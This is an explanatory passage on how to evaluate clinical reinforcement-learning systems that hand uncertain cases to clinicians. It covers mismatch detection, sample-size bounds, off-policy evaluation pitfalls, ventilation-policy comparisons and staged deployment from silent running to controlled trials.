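Increasing handovers from 12 to 36 barely changes the total number of harmful decisions, because clinicians make almost as many new mistakes on the extra routine cases as the rule prevents. If the developers counted only the decisions the system kept, they would see a clear improvement, from 1.9% harmful to 1.2%. They should therefore plot the outcome for all patients against the deferral rate and compare the rule with random handovers, which lower the total slightly because clinicians do better on average.

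*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a mismatch to the alarm. Ruth's walk began at 15:05, and her glucose reaches 70 mg/dL at 15:54. If a nurse needs 10 minutes to reach her, the alarm has to come within 39 minutes. A detector with delays of 10, 10, 10 and 90 minutes averages 30 minutes but is too late for one patient in four. A detector that always takes 35 minutes has a worse average but is never too late. The share of mismatches detected in time is therefore more useful than the average delay, provided that mismatches with no alarm count as late.

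Calibration, like conformal coverage, needs to be measured separately for the patients most likely to differ from those in the simulator. Suppose the system predicts a 5% chance of harm for each of 2,000 doses. Of the 1,800 doses for familiar patients, 5% are harmful, but of the 200 doses for patients recovering from surgery, 20% are. The overall rate is 6.5%, which looks nearly right.

The last measure is how much harm the whole human-machine team prevents. If the rule catches 5 of 6 harmful doses, staff answer 90% of calls in time, and clinicians choose a safe treatment in 80% of these difficult cases, the team prevents 60% of the harm. Researchers could measure how often staff respond in time and choose safely in a simulated ward, like the one where physicians reviewed unsafe sepsis doses.

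### Creating mismatches on purpose

If developers test the system on patients from the simulator that trained it, every patient responds as the simulator predicts, apart from random variation. The developers can count unnecessary handovers, but they can't measure how often the system misses a mismatch, because the test contains none. According to Nonalgorithmic, Li and colleagues raise a similar objection in their review of digital twins for mechanical heart support, warning that testing a policy in the simulator used to optimise it cannot provide independent confirmation.

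One solution is to train the policy and the deferral rule in a simulator that lacks some mechanism, then test them in one that includes it. For example, developers could delete the exercise equations from a simulator such as Resalat and colleagues', train in the reduced version, and test in the full version, where some patients go for a walk. They would know when each walk began, so they could measure the exact delay between its start and the handover. They could also run the same patient with and without a handover to see whether the handover helped, which is impossible with real records.

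The detection rate depends on the size of the mismatch. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL and the alarm threshold is 20 mg/dL. A walk that lowers the first reading by 27 mg/dL then triggers the alarm at that reading 76% of the time, while a walk that lowers it by 12 mg/dL triggers it 21% of the time. The lower rate may be acceptable if the smaller drop is harmless, so developers should report detection rates separately for different mismatch sizes.

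Developers can remove only the mechanisms they have thought of. If they know the test will involve exercise, they may also unintentionally tune the rule to rapid falls. It is safer for another team to choose what to remove and to include some runs with nothing removed.

A second simulator, built by different people from different data, can differ from the first in ways nobody planned. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) tested policies in a simulator based on intensive-care records. Double DQN, a standard algorithm with no penalty for unfamiliar treatments, more often met guidelines for taking patients off the ventilator than physicians' policies did. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a physiological simulator, in which a policy trained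 with the same algorithm met safety limits only 22.4% of the time, the worst result of any policy tested. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and measures were different, but a developer who had run only the first test would have been far too optimistic about the algorithm.

Developers can test deferral on real mismatches by withholding a hospital's records from training. With five hospitals, they can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each has been tested. They replay each patient's record with the doses clinicians gave and check whether the alarm comes before the patient deteriorates. This measures delays and false alarms on real patients, but it can't show how those patients would have responded to the system's own doses. Zhao recommends also testing across calendar time, staffing and treatment protocols, and warns that splitting records at random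 hides such differences.

Developers can also change one measurement at a time and see how the recommended dose responds. Ren and Liao did this with policies for sepsis. One policy, MedDT, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. Such cases would make a good test for a deferral rule, which ought to refer them to a clinician.

### How many cases are enough

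Suppose a deferral rule catches all of 300 mismatched cases. If its true missed deferral rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Even after a test with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

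The cases also have to be independent. If the rule tends to succeed or fail on all the readings from a walk together, 300 readings from 30 walks count as only about 30 cases, and the limit rises to almost 10%.

If one patient in 50 has a mismatch, a hospital would have to follow 15,000 patients to collect 300 cases. A simulator can generate 300 cases in minutes, but the 1% limit then applies only to the kind of mismatch it simulates, so 300 simulated walks provide no evidence about leaking infusion sets.

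### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Most researchers who test treatments on real data use off-policy evaluation. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Otten and colleagues, which found that all reinforcement learning systems for critically ill patients relied on it.

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded patients. If clinicians gave a treatment to 20% of similar patients and the new policy would always give it, each patient who received it counts five times and the others don't count at all. These weights multiply over a course of treatment. If clinicians chose the policy's treatment 80% of the time at each of the AI Clinician's 18 steps, only 1.8% of courses would match the policy throughout. Of the 3,417 admissions held out from the AI Clinician's training set, about 62 would match, each with a weight of about 56.

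With unequal weights, a few patients can dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one patient has a weight of 50 and 99 others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 8.5, so the 100 patients provide about as much information as nine equally weighted ones.

Deferral reduces this problem. At a step where the system defers, the clinician's recorded treatment is the policy's treatment, so the weight for that step is 1. If the system deferred at 12 of the 18 steps, the recorded courses would have to match the policy at only the other six, and 26% of them would. This assumes that clinicians act after a handover as they did before the system existed.

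*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for complete matches. It trains a network on every recorded step so that

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

and then averages $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over test patients. During training, $a$ is the treatment in the records, and the calculation assumes that the policy $\pi$ chooses all the later ones. In the final average, the policy chooses the first treatment as well. The estimates are steadier than with importance sampling, but the network has to guess the value of treatments that clinicians rarely gave. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches by using weighted records to correct the network's errors.

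Zhao asks researchers to use at least two of these approaches and to report the effective sample size and the share of decisions without reliable data. Disagreement between the estimates is a useful warning, but they can agree and still be wrong if they share a false assumption.

The earlier vasopressor example shows why. The policy withheld the drug from everyone, and 74% of the untreated patients in the records survived. Importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2 and estimates survival at 74%. Fitted Q-evaluation also estimates 74%, and the doubly robust correction is zero, which leaves that estimate unchanged. All three estimates are higher than the 70% survival among the clinicians' patients, but the policy's true survival rate is 65%. The methods agree because none of them can use the nurse's unrecorded impression.

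Testing on records from a second set of hospitals can repeat the mistake if clinicians there leave out the same information. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) describes VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings with an estimated value of 83.3 on one database and 84.1 on another, compared with 51.1 for clinicians. VentAI chose small breath volumes about three times as often as clinicians did, so its estimated value depends partly on treatments that appear less often in the records.

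Simple policies provide another check on the method. If an estimator gives random doses a higher value than clinicians' doses, nobody should trust its estimate for a learned policy. Luo used naive baselines such as random dosing to select an estimator for insulin dosing.

### When the test data share the error

Shengpu Tang and colleagues found a time misalignment in sepsis research that shows how test data can hide an error. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 mmHg at noon, a nurse starts a vasopressor at 12:30, and the pressure averages 70 from noon to 16:00. The drug helped produce that average, but the usual preprocessing pairs the average with the dose from the same four hours, as if the clinician had seen a pressure of 70 and then decided to start the drug.

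A policy that learns this false pattern scores well on test data with the same pairing. According to Emory University, Tang and colleagues found the error in 80% of the sepsis papers they examined. Pairing each state with the treatment in the following window corrects it. In their simulations, a policy trained on misaligned data left mortality unchanged, while one trained on correctly aligned data lowered it by 8–10%.

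Equal time windows can cause problems even when the alignment is right, because clinicians make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that policies trained on a regular schedule adapt poorly when the timing varies. Standard off-policy evaluation can miss this drop in performance, as Frost (2026) also reports in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*. A hospital could then start a clinical trial too early.

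The length of the window also matters. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* got its best overall results with steps of one or two hours, rather than the conventional four. Four-hour steps are also too long to measure detection delay in an emergency like Ruth's, which lasts less than an hour.

### Patients whose care matched the policy

Some studies compare patients by how closely their treatment matched the policy's advice. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes an early example in sepsis, in which Raghu and colleagues plotted hospital mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the doses agreed. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (2023), a study of patients waking from anaesthesia, also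 found worse outcomes where clinicians differed more from the policy.

A useless policy could produce the same pattern, for example by recommending a low vasopressor dose for everyone. The patients whose treatment differs most from this advice are those who received high doses, and they are usually the sickest.

VentPilot's gains in ventilator-free days come from this kind of comparison. Nonalgorithmic reports that the developers built the system with data from 3,002 patients at a Seoul hospital. They then tested it on 283 patients from that hospital, where the difference was 5.0 days, and on 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic, where it was 3.1 days. Testing at a second institution is a strength, and they weighted the patients to adjust for recorded differences between them.

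Unrecorded differences between patients could still explain much of the gain. Suppose half the patients are easy to treat and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half average 10. If care matches the policy for 70% of the easy patients and 30% of the difficult ones, the matched group averages 17 days and the unmatched group 13. The groups would differ by 4 days even though the policy had no effect. Weighting removes this difference only if the records contain whatever made the easy patients easier to treat.

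Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but it too used recorded care, so it could share this bias. VentPilot's developers call for further clinical evaluation of its safety, usability and impact. Nonalgorithmic reports no figures that measure whether the system can detect when its advice is unreliable.

### Two tests of the same ventilation policies

Yu and colleagues evaluated policies using patient records and a simulator. They trained the policies on 80% of a dataset of 11,585 patients from the MIMIC databases and kept the rest for testing. Every two hours, a policy chose five ventilator settings, including the oxygen level and the breathing rate. The reward combined 90-day survival with improvements in a severity score and in driving pressure, which reflects how much each breath stretches the lungs.

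The simulator models the heart and lungs with physiological equations. Yu and colleagues created 98 "digital twins" by drawing parameters from ranges calibrated on patients in Aachen, Germany. The simulated patients therefore differed from the training patients in both their hospital and the way they were modelled. A policy met the safety limits if it kept blood oxygen at or above 60 mmHg, carbon dioxide at or below 60 mmHg, and peak airway pressure at or below 35 cmH₂O.

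| Policy | Estimated value from records | Safety limits met in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ, which stays close to recorded treatments | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent, which uses conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL, Yu and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Across the first three rows, the higher a policy's estimated value, the less often it met the safety limits. A hospital that used the records to choose between DeepVent and its clinicians would have picked the one that did worse in simulation.

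Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limitations of off-policy evaluation. That probably explains part of it, but the two tests also measured different things, because the reward did not directly include the three safety limits. The simulator may also be wrong about some patients. The result is still a good reason to distrust a high score based on records alone.

The evidence that T-CQL outperforms clinicians is weaker. The percentages correspond to 47 successes for T-CQL and 43 for the clinicians' policy among the 98 simulated patients. Even if T-CQL succeeded with all 43 of those patients and four more, chance alone would put all four differing outcomes in the same policy's favor one time in eight.

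Yu and colleagues also checked the policies' estimated values for unfamiliar patients. Without the intermediate rewards, the highest possible value was 1. Double DQN's estimates were well above that, so they excluded that policy from further comparison on the records. DeepVent passed the check, but its estimates could still be wrong because the check only detects impossible values.

T-CQL produces an uncertainty score, which Yu and colleagues propose as a warning flag. The network calculates a number $\psi_i$ for each of the last $L$ steps in the patient's history, and the score is the variance of these numbers:

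$$u = \mathrm{Var}(\psi_1, \dots, \psi_L)$$

This score is different from disagreement between models. It could be high for a familiar patient whose condition is changing quickly and low for a stable patient whom the model misunderstands. During training, the score increases the penalty on unfamiliar treatments. Because that penalty is never negative, training can reduce it by making the score smaller, and the published formula does not tie the score to actual errors.

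Yu and colleagues report no test of the score as a deferral signal. They could test it on the same 98 simulated patients by checking whether the score was higher in the 51 for whom T-CQL failed to meet the limits, and whether it rose early enough for a clinician to change the settings.

### From silent running to controlled trials

Zhao orders the evidence for medical reinforcement learning into six levels. The first four are a clinically sensible definition of the problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, and stress tests. The fifth is prospective evaluation, which follows patients forward in time, and the sixth is monitoring after launch. To reach the fifth level, Zhao recommends starting with replayed records and simulation, then moving to external validation, silent deployment, limited decision support and finally controlled trials. In this sequence,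 VentPilot has reached external validation.

In silent deployment, the system runs on live data but nobody sees its output. On Ruth's ward it would log the prediction of 145 mg/dL, the reading of 118 and the time it would have called a nurse. Later events would show how many alarms were useful and how many came in time. The test would also expose timing errors like those in the sepsis papers, because the system can't use a measurement that nobody has taken yet.

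During silent running, patients still receive the treatment their clinicians choose. A policy that gives more insulin than they do would lead patients into states that silent running never reaches, where the simulator's predictions could fail. Nobody responds to the silent alarms either, so the test can't measure whether staff would answer them in time or start to ignore them.

Limited decision support is the first stage at which the policy's advice can affect patients. The hospital could start with easily reversible treatments and require a clinician to approve each one. Zhao asks researchers to specify in advance when clinicians can override the policy and how the analysis will count those overrides. When the policy defers, the hospital should also record how long the clinician took to respond and what they did.

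A controlled trial can then test whether patients do better. To measure the effect of deferral itself, the trial needs one group treated with the full system and another treated with the same policy but no deferral. Ordinary clinical supervision would protect the second group. Comparing the full system only with usual care would not separate the effect of deferral from that of the policy.

Such a trial could be large. If 4% of patients in one group had severe low glucose and deferral halved this to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might have to assign whole wards instead of individual patients, because a nurse answering handovers has less time for the ward's other patients. That would increase the number of patients needed.

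A *micro-randomised trial* assigns the action at random many times for each person, which suits frequent, low-stakes decisions. Zhao recommends it for health apps that adapt their messages to the user. A hospital might use one for cases close to the deferral threshold if clinicians considered both deferring and not deferring safe, but it could never deliberately withhold a handover from Ruth at 15:30.

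Zhao describes prospective evaluations in this field as scarce. In the 16-patient trial of Wang and colleagues' insulin system, the 90.2% adoption rate measured how often doctors accepted the advice, not whether the system should have withheld it. HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which either an AI device or staff controlled the oxygen given to 300 patients at four US hospitals. Patients spent 85% of the time in the target range with the device and 63% with staff. HealthDay doesn't describe the device as a reinforcement learning system and gives no figures for handovers, but the trial shows that hospitals can run a randomised comparison of automatic and manual treatment. A similar trial could also record whether the device alerted staff before a patient left the target range.

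Zhao recommends monitoring the system's actions, patients' outcomes, overrides and data quality after launch, with a review or a return to the previous version if they change substantially. The deferral rate would be hard to interpret alone because it falls both when the system improves and when it stops detecting its mistakes. The hospital could distinguish these cases by having clinicians review a random 2% of the decisions that the system keeps. At a 30% deferral rate, clinicians on the 20-patient ward would review about 610 decisions a year. If one in 84 of the kept doses were harmful, as in the earlier example, those reviews would include about seven missed deferrals.
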